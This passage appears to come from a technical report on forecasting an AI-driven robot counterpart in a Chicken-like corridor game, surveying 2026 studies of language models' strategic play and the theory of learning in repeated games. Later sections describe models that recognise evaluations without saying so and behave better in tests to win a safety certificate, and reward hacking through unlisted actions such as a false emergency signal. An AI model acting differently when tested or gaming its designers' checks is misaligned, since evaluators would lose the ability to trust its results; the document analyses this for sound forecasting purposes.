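*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* tested newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B). The researchers built four games in which each level up to about 10 leads to a different action. The corridor does not separate the levels this way, because levels 1 and 3 both yield.

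When the prompt described how the opponent reasoned, the models responded accurately. Their errors came from reasoning too many or too few steps rather than from responding badly to the move they expected. But their accuracy fell sharply in some games when they had to infer the opponent's reasoning level from 30 of its past moves. A counterpart that has read the analyst's policy may therefore respond well to it, but one with only a log of past meetings may estimate *r* poorly.

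In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined the internal beliefs of three models. They trained *linear probes*, which are simple formulas, to predict hidden facts about the game from the numbers a model computes just before it acts. These facts included the opponent's strategy in a repeated two-action game and an opponent's card in a form of poker. The researchers also asked the models directly about these facts.

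The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons, so an analyst who asks a language model for a forecast may get a less accurate estimate than a probe could extract from it. However, the internal estimates gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds, and they drifted away from Bayes' rule as a game went on.

The models also failed to use that information well. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that acting optimally on the probes' estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Stating those estimates in the prompt did not consistently help. Part of the problem was that the models preferred certain letters, so a model might choose action A partly because of its label.

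A probe finds information in the model, but the model may not use that information as a belief. The prompt for the repeated game also required a single-letter answer with no written reasoning. The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, all small or old by December 2026. These results probably understate what a current model can do when it has time to reason, but a robot that must decide quickly may not have that time.

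The analyst can allow for such failures with an error rate. If the counterpart takes the wrong action 30% of the time, the forecast of 0.10 for *r* between 0.5 and 1 rises to 0.34, and the analyst should yield instead of pushing.

### Fixed depth and equilibrium play

A level-k forecaster also needs to know whether the counterpart's level changes during play. Teo (2026) studied this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Combining the sizes with different settings and instructions gave 360 test conditions.

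One of the games was a ten-round *public goods game*. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round and can put any number into a shared pot, which pays every player 0.4 for each token, so a player earns the most by contributing nothing. People typically contribute about half their tokens at first and less in later rounds. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, regardless of model size.

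The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not defect in a final round that the prompt had announced. Teo concludes that a model picks a level that suits the general kind of game, keeps it throughout and does not revise its beliefs between rounds. The level depends on the model's size.

The flat contributions are good evidence that these models did not adapt, but weaker evidence of their reasoning level. Contributing nothing is the best response to anything the others do, so a player at any level above 0 should contribute nothing. Models that keep contributing must either be at level 0 or care about something besides their own tokens. Qwen 2.5 is also an old model family, and most of the versions Teo tested are very small.

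Newer models sometimes change their play when they know which round is the last. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, collected 826,990 decisions from 25 models in 38 games. In ten-round games of cooperation, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, while GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. An analyst who predicted Gemini 3 Pro's tenth move from how often it had cooperated in the first nine rounds would have been badly wrong.

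Stronger models also play closer to equilibrium in games of pure conflict. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated 50 new betting games with hidden cards, so that no model could have memorised the solutions. Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Two of the twelve, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were added in September 2026 and are the most recent models in any of the studies here, though their makers have since released newer versions.

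In 27 of the games, the researchers could calculate the equilibrium exactly. The leading models did as well as equilibrium play would, and the weaker ones lost to it. Telling a model its opponent's strategy raised its winnings by about 0.7 chips per game, so it could have won more with a better guess about its opponent.

An analyst gains little by forecasting a counterpart that plays an equilibrium in such a game, as with an opponent who tosses a fair coin in matching pennies. But these games were zero-sum, so every equilibrium gives a player the same value. In the corridor, being good at finding an equilibrium does not determine which robot gives way. Affonso found a similar split across games, with the 25 models behaving much alike in competition and coordination but cooperating at rates from 1.5% to 71.5% in the prisoner's dilemma.

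### How often language models give way

Kundu and colleagues tested five models in a game of Chicken with the same structure as the corridor but a larger penalty for colliding. If one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. Both get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they both go straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes straight 10% of the time. Most of the models chose this strategy.

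If a model computes the mixed equilibrium of any game it plays, it would push one time in three in the corridor. If it has learned to swerve nine times in ten in any game that looks like Chicken, it would push one time in ten (*q* = 0.10). Against that model, pushing has an expected utility of 0.50 and yielding has −0.20. Results from a single set of payoffs can't distinguish these explanations, but also testing the model with the corridor's payoffs could.

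*GT-HarmBench* (2026) gives a broader estimate from 15 models and 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. Both sides cooperated in 77% of the Chicken scenarios, compared with 47% of those based on the prisoner's dilemma. One or both sides pushed in the other 23% of Chicken scenarios, so the average rate of pushing per side was between 11.5% (if only one side pushed each time) and 23% (if both did).

Both figures are below one third. If the corridor's stakes affect the counterpart in the same way, an analyst who knew only that it was one of these models should therefore push. Knowing which model it is would help further, because models that defected in the prisoner's dilemma also tended to defect in Chicken.

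### Counterparts that expect to be matched

The usual formula for the counterpart's expected utility assumes that its belief about the analyst, *r*, is the same whichever action it considers. Some language models instead treat their own choice as evidence about what a similar opponent will choose, an approach that philosophers call *evidential decision theory*.

Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, then had them play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player 0. Suppose a model predicts that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability *s* and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*s* and defecting has an expected payoff of 1, so the model should cooperate when *s* is above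 1/2.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and all six had switched by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell at higher levels. The researchers drew only ten samples per condition and chose mostly cheaper models, so the exact rates are uncertain.

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, Cuhel, Za and Panos found that a counterpart's resemblance to a model affects the model's cooperation because it suggests that the two will choose alike. The model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched its own as with a copy of itself.

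This kind of reasoning has a strong effect in the corridor. Suppose the counterpart thinks the analyst will match its choice with probability *s* and will otherwise push with probability *r*. If it yields, the chance that the analyst pushes is (1 − *s*)*r*. If it pushes, the chance is *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*. With the original payoffs, it prefers to push only if

*r* < (1 − 5*s*) / (3(1 − *s*)).

When *s* is 0, the threshold is the usual one third. It falls to about 0.19 at *s* = 0.1, and from *s* = 0.2 upward the counterpart always yields. In Kundu and colleagues' version of Chicken, the same calculation puts the point above which the counterpart always yields at *s* = 1/11. This fits their results, since a stated similarity of 10% or more usually made the models swerve every time.

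A counterpart may overestimate *s*. When models read another model's answers and reasoning, they rated its similarity to themselves at 62% to 99%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that came from random coin tosses. An analyst who expects the counterpart to overestimate *s* should lower the forecast of a push. But if the analyst's robot runs the same model as the counterpart, the similarity may be real, and the same reasoning could lead both robots to push.

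### Forecasting from a few test cases

An analyst may be able to predict a model's behaviour without knowing why it acts as it does. Cuhel and colleagues analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. They then developed a method that uses a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 *calibration scenarios* to predict its behaviour in others. The predictions had an average *R*² of 0.51, and the best result was 0.70.

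*R*² compares the squared errors of the predictions with those from always guessing the average. A value of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means perfect prediction. With an *R*² of 0.51, the squared errors fall by about half, so the typical error falls by only 30%. With an *R*² of 0.70, the typical error falls by 45%.

Suppose a model's rate of pushing varies between corridors around an average of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.20. An analyst who knows only the average should always yield, and would average −0.80 per meeting. If the rates roughly follow a bell curve, predictions with an *R*² of 0.51 would raise that payoff by about 0.09, because the analyst could identify many of the corridors where pushing is better. Knowing the exact rate in each corridor would raise it by about 0.15. Five to ten tests could therefore provide more than half of the possible benefit.

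The gain would be smaller if the real meeting differed from the test scenarios more than the scenarios differed from each other. Cuhel and colleagues also found that telling models to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. A forecast based on tests that left out the owner's instructions could therefore be wrong in either direction.

Forecasts can also become outdated when the owner upgrades the model. In Affonso's tests, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. The analyst should repeat the calibration for each version, since a newer model may cooperate more or less than the one it replaces.

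With more data, the analyst could use a program to search for the opponent model. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) argue that existing models of human play do not fully capture how language models behave. They used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, to find readable rules that fit the behaviour of people and language models in games such as repeated rock-paper-scissors. The analyst could add such a rule to the forecast as another opponent type.

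### A mixture for the corridor

For a language-model counterpart, the analyst can base the opponent types on these findings and set how often each type pushes. The weights below are illustrative.

| Opponent type | Weight | Chance of a push |
|---|---|---|
| Usually gives way in games like Chicken | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Plays the mixed equilibrium | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Expects the analyst to match its choice, so yields | 0.15 | 0.05 |
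| Expects the analyst to yield, so pushes | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Follows the order or labels of the options | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The rates of 0.05 and 0.95 include a 5% chance of error. The rate for the last type assumes that the order and labels vary between meetings. The forecast is 0.35, just above one third, so the analyst should yield.

The analyst then runs ten trials with the same model, which pushes in two of them. Bayes' rule raises the weight of the first type to 0.55 and that of the equilibrium player to 0.32. The weight of the type that expects the analyst to yield drops almost to zero. The forecast falls to 0.18, and the analyst should push, because pushing has an expected utility of 0.08, compared with −0.37 for yielding.

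These trials measure how the model behaves under the analyst's prompt, but the real robot follows its owner's prompt. An opponent type for a language model therefore has to specify the prompt as well as the model, and the analyst should vary the units, language and instructions between sets of trials. Suppose the model pushes 20% of the time when the prompt gives costs in cents or dollars, but 80% of the time when it gives them as fractions of a thousand dollars. If the three prompts are equally likely, the forecast probability of a push is 0.40 and the analyst should yield.

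The owner may also have told the robot always to push, which no trial of the bare model could reveal. The analyst should give this possibility its own probability and not lower it because of the trials. If the robot has a 18% chance of pushing without that instruction, pushing remains the better choice as long as the probability of the instruction is below about 18%.

Once real meetings begin, the analyst can update the whole mixture, including the probability of such an instruction. Keeping separate counts of what the counterpart does after it has pushed and after it has yielded also makes sense, because in the games Han and colleagues studied, all five models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on the other player's.

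## What makes a learning opponent hard to predict

The forecast for a language-model counterpart relied on a list of opponent types and a set of trials. It works if the list includes a type close to the counterpart's real one, the trials resemble real meetings, and the counterpart keeps behaving as it did before. A counterpart that learns from the analyst can end up unlike any type on the list just by responding well to what the analyst does.

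### Two players who try to predict each other

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) use a version of matching pennies with snacks as prizes to illustrate the problem. If both players show heads, player A gets an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, A gets a milk shake. If the coins differ, player B gets a coke or a bag of chips. The players meet once a day, and each knows their own tastes but not the other's.

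Suppose B has been alternating, so A predicts tails and shows tails. If B is also a good predictor, it foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Whenever both players make a definite choice, one of them loses. A loser who cares only about the current round must have predicted wrongly, because with a correct prediction it would have shown the other side of the coin.

Both players can therefore predict well only if they randomise. But a rational player randomises only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected utility. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, for example, B will randomise only if B's tastes for the four snacks satisfy one exact equation. B's forecast depends only on past play and initial beliefs, so on any given day there are finitely many possible forecasts, each with its own equation. B's tastes could be any numbers within a range,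 so the probability that they satisfy one of these equations is zero.

Foster and Young prove that players who plan ahead can still fail to learn to predict each other. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which each payoff has a small private component and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. For almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not approach a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any initial beliefs and any way of learning from observed actions. "Learning to predict" means that the average squared error of the forecasts shrinks to zero, so a player can fail to learn and still forecast well in many rounds. According to the published abstract, the failures occur "a positive fraction of the time".

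### Beliefs that contain a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives an earlier, more hopeful result. Each player starts with beliefs about the other's *strategy*, a complete rule for what to do after any history of play, and updates them with Bayes' rule. Game theorists say these beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give the other player's true strategy some positive probability, however small. When both players' beliefs meet this condition, their forecasts eventually become accurate. If the players also maximise expected utility, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

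Even a small grain of truth limits the number of bad forecasts. Suppose the counterpart follows a fixed program that makes no random choices, and the analyst initially gives that program a probability of 1%. The analyst's forecasts must then give the whole record of the counterpart's moves a probability of at least 1%, because the true program alone contributes that much. Five forecasts that each gave the actual move less than a one-third chance would push that probability below 1/243, or about 0.4%, so there can be at most four. An analyst who considers one meeting at a time collides with this robot only after such a forecast, so they will collide at most four times, however often they meet.

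The condition is much harder to meet when the counterpart is also forecasting. Suppose each player in matching pennies believes that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias. Each counts the other's past choices and shows the side more likely to win. Neither player is tossing a coin, so each has ruled out what the other is doing. The two robots that counted each other's pushes and collided at every third meeting made the same mistake, since each assumed that the other pushed at a fixed rate.

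In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) proved that in many repeated games, players who optimise and hold suitably open-minded beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not play. Nachbar (2003) generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*.

Nachbar's 1996 working paper explains why adding more strategies to the list does not solve the problem. For any matching pennies strategy that makes no random choices, some opposing strategy beats it in every round. A player who took that opposing strategy seriously would learn to predict it and change course, so the original strategy can be optimal only if the player has in effect ruled the opposing one out. But the opposing strategy is no more complicated than the original and may differ only in which side of the coin it shows, so an open-minded player has no good reason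 to exclude it.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that this requirement is too strong, because players need to predict only the play that results from their own optimal choices, not everything an opponent could do. In the corridor, a robot that always pushes is harmed most by an opponent that also pushes. But that opponent loses 4 at every meeting, so it would not keep pushing if it were optimising and predicting correctly.

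Norman's test for whether the conflict remains compares two payoffs for each player: the most the player can get from a definite action when the opponent replies in its own interest, and the lowest payoff to which the opponent could hold the player. If the first is below the second for both players, sufficiently impatient players cannot reconcile learning with optimising. In matching pennies, the payoffs are −1 and 0. In the corridor, they are 1 and −2, so the conflict does not arise.

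One of Norman's examples applies to the corridor if we rename each robot's options "analyst first" and "counterpart first". Both robots believe that the other's strategy depends on at most a certain number of past meetings, and they consider all such strategies equally likely. They can then act at random until exactly one of them pushes, and follow a predictable pattern from then on. However, both must know this limit. The result also shows only that such learning is possible, and doesn't determine which robot will go first.

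### Programs that can ask about themselves

A full solution to the grain of truth problem needs a set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that set. Simple cases have been known since Kalai and Lehrer's work. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown date, or until its opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response is a strategy of the same kind.

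*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) presents a much larger set. Two programs that simulate each other never finish, so the paper gives every program access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program also uses the oracle.

Suppose a robot asks the oracle whether the robot is more likely to push than to yield, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random with equal chances. The robot then pushes exactly half the time, and neither answer is false.

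Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, show that the set includes every strategy an ordinary computer could follow, as well as best responses to beliefs about the set. They also prove that players with such beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game, which they say the 2016 paper did not fully prove.

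This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems. Nachbar's theorem requires that for every randomising strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions the first might take, but some strategies that use the oracle have no such deterministic version. Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs that can be any real number in a range, whereas here the oracle's random answers can make two actions exactly equal in value.

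The solution is of little direct use to the analyst. A computer can approximate the oracle's answers with a series of guesses that eventually settle, but it can't determine when they have settled. All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. Arranging a shared oracle between two rival firms is as hard as arranging a common prior.

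*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles, but its agents predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. An agent that is unsure what it will do can then treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents converge to an equilibrium that takes such similarity into account, and two copies of the same agent can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. An analyst whose robot runs the same model as the counterpart therefore can't assume that learning will lead to a Nash equilibrium.

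*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) makes assumptions closer to how language models work. Each agent samples a single hypothesis about its opponent, with more probable hypotheses more likely to be drawn, and best-responds to it instead of maximising expected utility over all its beliefs. Suppose such an agent in the corridor is 80% sure that the other robot always yields and 20% sure that it always pushes. The agent pushes 80% of the time, for an expected utility of −0.08. Always pushing would give 0, so sampling lowers expected utility only slightly here. This loss disappears as the agent becomes sure of the right hypothesis.

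Kang proves that agents of this kind eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, and tests the idea with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games. Agents that predicted only the next move could reach an equilibrium of a single round, but agents had to compare plans for the whole game to keep up cooperation. The proof assumes that each agent has a finite list of strategies that includes the opponent's true one. Kang wrote the lists for the experiments so that wrong hypotheses would soon be contradicted, but an analyst who meets another firm's robot has no such list.

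### What the theorems rule out

These results mean that an analyst forecasting one counterpart has no forecasting rule that works against every opponent, because an opponent could always do whatever the rule assigns a lower probability. Nachbar notes in a working paper that the forecast would then be wrong by at least one half every time. The results also show that in games like matching pennies with private payoffs, two perfectly rational players can't both learn to predict each other.

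The analyst may still be the one who predicts well. Foster and Young's theorem guarantees only that at least one player fails to predict the other, and real opponents are not perfectly rational. In Gallego and colleagues' experiments, the type-averaging learner predicted a reasoning opponent's coin 93% of the time. Foster and Young add that an outside observer may find regular averages even when the players can't predict each other. For example, if both players in ordinary matching pennies respond to each other's past frequencies, each side of the coin comes up about half the time in the long run. Such averages could help an owner budget for repairs, but not help the robot choose its next move.

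An opponent that does the opposite of what the analyst expects is also less of a threat in the corridor, because it would push whenever the analyst expected it to yield, and lose 4 each time. An opponent that is about to push gets 1 if the analyst expects it to and −4 if not, so it benefits from being predictable. One that is about to yield gets −2 if the analyst expects that, but 0 if the analyst wrongly expects a push. Both do better when the analyst expects a push, so the analyst should worry less about hidden intentions than about an opponent that builds a reputation for pushing, as the opponent-shaping algorithm LOQA in effect did.

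This assumes that the counterpart's payoffs are roughly those in the table. Foster and Young show that if every payoff in a game has a normally distributed private component, prediction has some chance of failing, because large enough private components can turn any game into one like matching pennies.

### Actions missing from the list

The analyst's simulation can only return actions that the analyst has listed. Suppose the counterpart can broadcast a false emergency signal that makes other robots stop, but the analyst has not thought of this. The forecast probability of the signal is then zero, however many draws the analyst runs. If the counterpart sends the signal, the analyst can't use Bayes' rule to update, because the signal has zero probability under every opponent type on the list.

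A more capable agent is more likely to find actions that the analyst has not listed. AI developers call this problem *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The analyst can ask engineers or another AI model to search for unlisted actions, but searchers less capable than the counterpart will probably miss some.

The analyst can still allow for actions that nobody has thought of by giving them a combined probability, *u*. Suppose the forecast among the listed actions is *q* = 0.20, which makes pushing better than yielding by 0.4. Let *L* be how much worse pushing would be than yielding if the counterpart did something unlisted. The analyst should then push only if

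(1 − *u*) × 0.4 > *uL*.

If *L* is 2, the same as in an ordinary collision, pushing is better as long as *u* is below about 17%. If *L* is 20, because the unlisted action could destroy a robot that pushes, the limit falls to about 2%. The size of the possible loss matters as much as the probability, and the analyst can usually estimate the loss better because they know what their own robot is worth.

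Listing results instead of actions also helps. Whatever the counterpart does, the lane will end up free or blocked, and the analyst's robot will be damaged or not. Records of past incidents give some idea of how often each result occurs, including from causes nobody predicted. When the cause is new, the records are less useful for estimating how the analyst's own choice affects the chance of each result.

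### A counterpart with more computing power

Adversarial risk analysis requires the analyst to solve the counterpart's decision problem many times. If the counterpart can solve a problem that the analyst cannot, the analyst's program will find an inferior solution and forecast that the counterpart will choose it.

Learning from behaviour also becomes harder as the counterpart's strategy becomes more complicated. Each meeting in the corridor has four possible results, so a robot that responds to the last three meetings can have a different response to each of 64 patterns. One that responds to the last ten can have 1,048,576 different responses, one for each pattern. If the analyst considers all such deterministic rules equally likely, they can only forecast 0.5 the first time a pattern comes up. At 20 meetings a day, seeing every pattern once would take more than 140 years.

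With a prior that favours simple programs, the analyst needs far less data. Suppose the analyst halves a program's probability for each extra bit in its length. If the opponent runs a 20-bit program, that program starts with a probability of about one in a million, and by the same argument as before, the analyst will give the opponent's actual move less than a one-third chance at most 12 times. But there are about a million programs of that length, and the analyst would have to run them all without knowing which will ever finish. This takes more computation, which a weaker party lacks.

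Nachbar's argument suggests that the player with more computing power has a lasting advantage. If a player can predict every strategy up to some level of complexity, taking full advantage of those predictions generally requires a strategy more complex than that. An opponent limited to the same level can't predict this strategy, but one with more computing power might.

The analyst does not always need to solve the counterpart's problem, though. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. In the corridor, the analyst needs to know only whether the probability of a push is above or below one third, and a count of past pushes may be enough. When even a rough forecast like this is impossible, a player in matching pennies can still break even on average by tossing a coin.

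A counterpart that can predict the analyst perfectly may be easier to deal with. Its prediction has the same effect as seeing the analyst enter the lane first, so when *X* is between 2 and 6, it yields to an analyst who is certain to push. It won't yield if its owner has already set it to push regardless of what it predicts.

### Trials that the counterpart recognises

Trials with the counterpart's model are among the analyst's best evidence, but they can mislead if the model can tell a trial from a real meeting. Language models can sometimes recognise an evaluation without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so the analyst can't rely on that reasoning to tell whether the model has recognised a trial. A model that recognises a trial may still behave as it would in a real meeting, but the analyst can't assume so.

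Suppose a robot recognises 80% of trials as trials and pushes in 10% of those, but pushes 60% of the time in the other trials and in real meetings. It will push in about 20 of 100 trials. With starting counts of 1, the analyst's forecast is 21/102, or 0.21, with a standard deviation of only 0.04, so pushing looks safe for the analyst. But in real meetings, the analyst's expected utility is −2 for pushing and −1.2 for yielding. A thousand more trials would make the analyst more confident in the wrong forecast.

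The analyst should therefore give some probability, *h*, to the possibility that the trials are uninformative. If the forecast without trials is 0.40, the overall forecast is

0.21(1 − *h*) + 0.40*h*,

and the analyst should yield only if *h* is above about 66%. But if the analyst suspects that the robot yields in trials to hide a 95% chance of pushing in real meetings, a probability of 17% is enough to change the advice.

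Records of real meetings can help the analyst estimate *h*, and so can trials that the robot is less likely to recognise as trials, such as ordinary deliveries in a working building. More of the original trials can't help, because both hypotheses predict the same results in them. If the robot's behaviour changes as the trials become more realistic, the analyst should trust the earlier ones less.

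A forecast based on trials the robot recognises can be too low or too high. If its maker needs a safety certificate, the robot may have learned to yield in tests, and the forecast would then underestimate how often it pushes. If it has learned to discourage rivals, it may push more often when it recognises one of their trials, which would make the forecast too high.

### Updates and habits from other agents

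A counterpart can also change for reasons unrelated to the analyst. Affonso found large differences in cooperation between model versions, which suggests that the record of a counterpart's past behavior may be useless once its owner installs a new model.

The forget factor deals with this by continually discarding old data, even when nothing has changed. The analyst can instead estimate how likely it is that the robot's model has been replaced. Suppose the current robot pushes by mistake 2% of the time, and before each meeting there is a 2% chance that its owner has replaced the model. Of the new models, 40% always push and the rest always yield. After one push, the probability that the robot has a new model that always pushes is 0.29, and the probability of a push at the next meeting is 0.31, so the analyst still pushes. After a second push in a row, the probability of another push rises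 to about 0.94 and the analyst yields.

This takes two collisions, the same as with a forget factor of 0.8, but the analyst keeps the whole record as long as nothing has changed. However, the analyst has to estimate how often updates happen and what the new models are like. If owners announce their updates, the analyst can start again with each new version.

Behaviour can also spread between agents without any update. A robot that learns by observation may start to push after seeing another robot in its fleet push and get through. Trials of a single robot would not reveal this, because there would be no other robot to copy.

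Suppose a quarter of the robots in the counterpart's fleet had a neighbour that pushed, and that these robots pushed 44% of the time while the others pushed 2% of the time. The average rate of pushing would be 0.25 × 44% + 0.75 × 2%, or about 13%. An analyst who knew only this average would always push, because it is below one third. That would be a mistake against the robots with a pushing neighbour, because their rate is above one third.

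The analyst should therefore record which robots the counterpart has worked with, as well as its model and prompt. If one robot starts to push, others that run the same model may soon do the same, so a hundred pooled records may contain much less evidence than a hundred independent trials.

### Making the forecast matter less

All of these problems can leave the analyst with a list of types that doesn't include the true one. A *residual type*, standing for behaviour the list doesn't cover, lets the analyst notice this. Suppose the only listed type pushes 5% of the time, and the analyst gives 5% of the probability to a residual type that pushes half the time. The counterpart actually pushes at every other meeting, starting with the first. Without the residual type, the analyst would keep pushing and average −1.5. With it, the analyst collides three times in the first five meetings, then always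 yields and averages −1.

The residual type has protected the analyst here but has not learned the pattern. If it also kept separate counts for what the counterpart does after pushing and after yielding, the analyst would eventually yield when the counterpart pushed, push when the counterpart yielded, and average −0.5. A more flexible residual type can learn more patterns but needs more data.

The analyst can also limit losses directly. Yielding guarantees at least −2 per meeting, and a collision loses 2 more than that. An analyst who follows the forecast but switches permanently to yielding after five collisions can therefore never fall more than 10 below the guaranteed total. This holds for any counterpart, whether it is learning, pretending or much more capable, as long as it has no unlisted action that can harm a robot that yields. However, an ordinary counterpart that sometimes pushes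 by mistake will eventually trigger the limit, so the analyst should allow more collisions over a longer series of meetings.

Commitments can reduce the need for a forecast. A coin toss that both robots can see is one example, but it works only if both sides accept the result. Suppose instead the owners sign a contract that gives the robots the right of way on alternate days. An owner whose robot pushes on the wrong day pays a fine worth *F* on the counterpart's utility scale. On the analyst's day, the counterpart's payoffs are as follows.

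| | Analyst yields | Analyst pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Counterpart yields** | 0 | −2 |
| **Counterpart pushes** | 1 − *F* | −*X* − *F* |

If *F* is more than 2, yielding is better for the counterpart whatever the analyst does, even if a collision does it no harm. The analyst no longer needs to know *X*, or what the counterpart expects the analyst to do, which caused most of the trouble in the earlier forecasts.

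The fine works only if the building can detect a violation and the robot responds to the penalty. The contract binds the owner, but the robot acts on what its training rewarded, which may not have included avoiding fines. So the analyst still needs to forecast whether the robot will comply, and can push on the analyst's own days if the probability of compliance is above two thirds.
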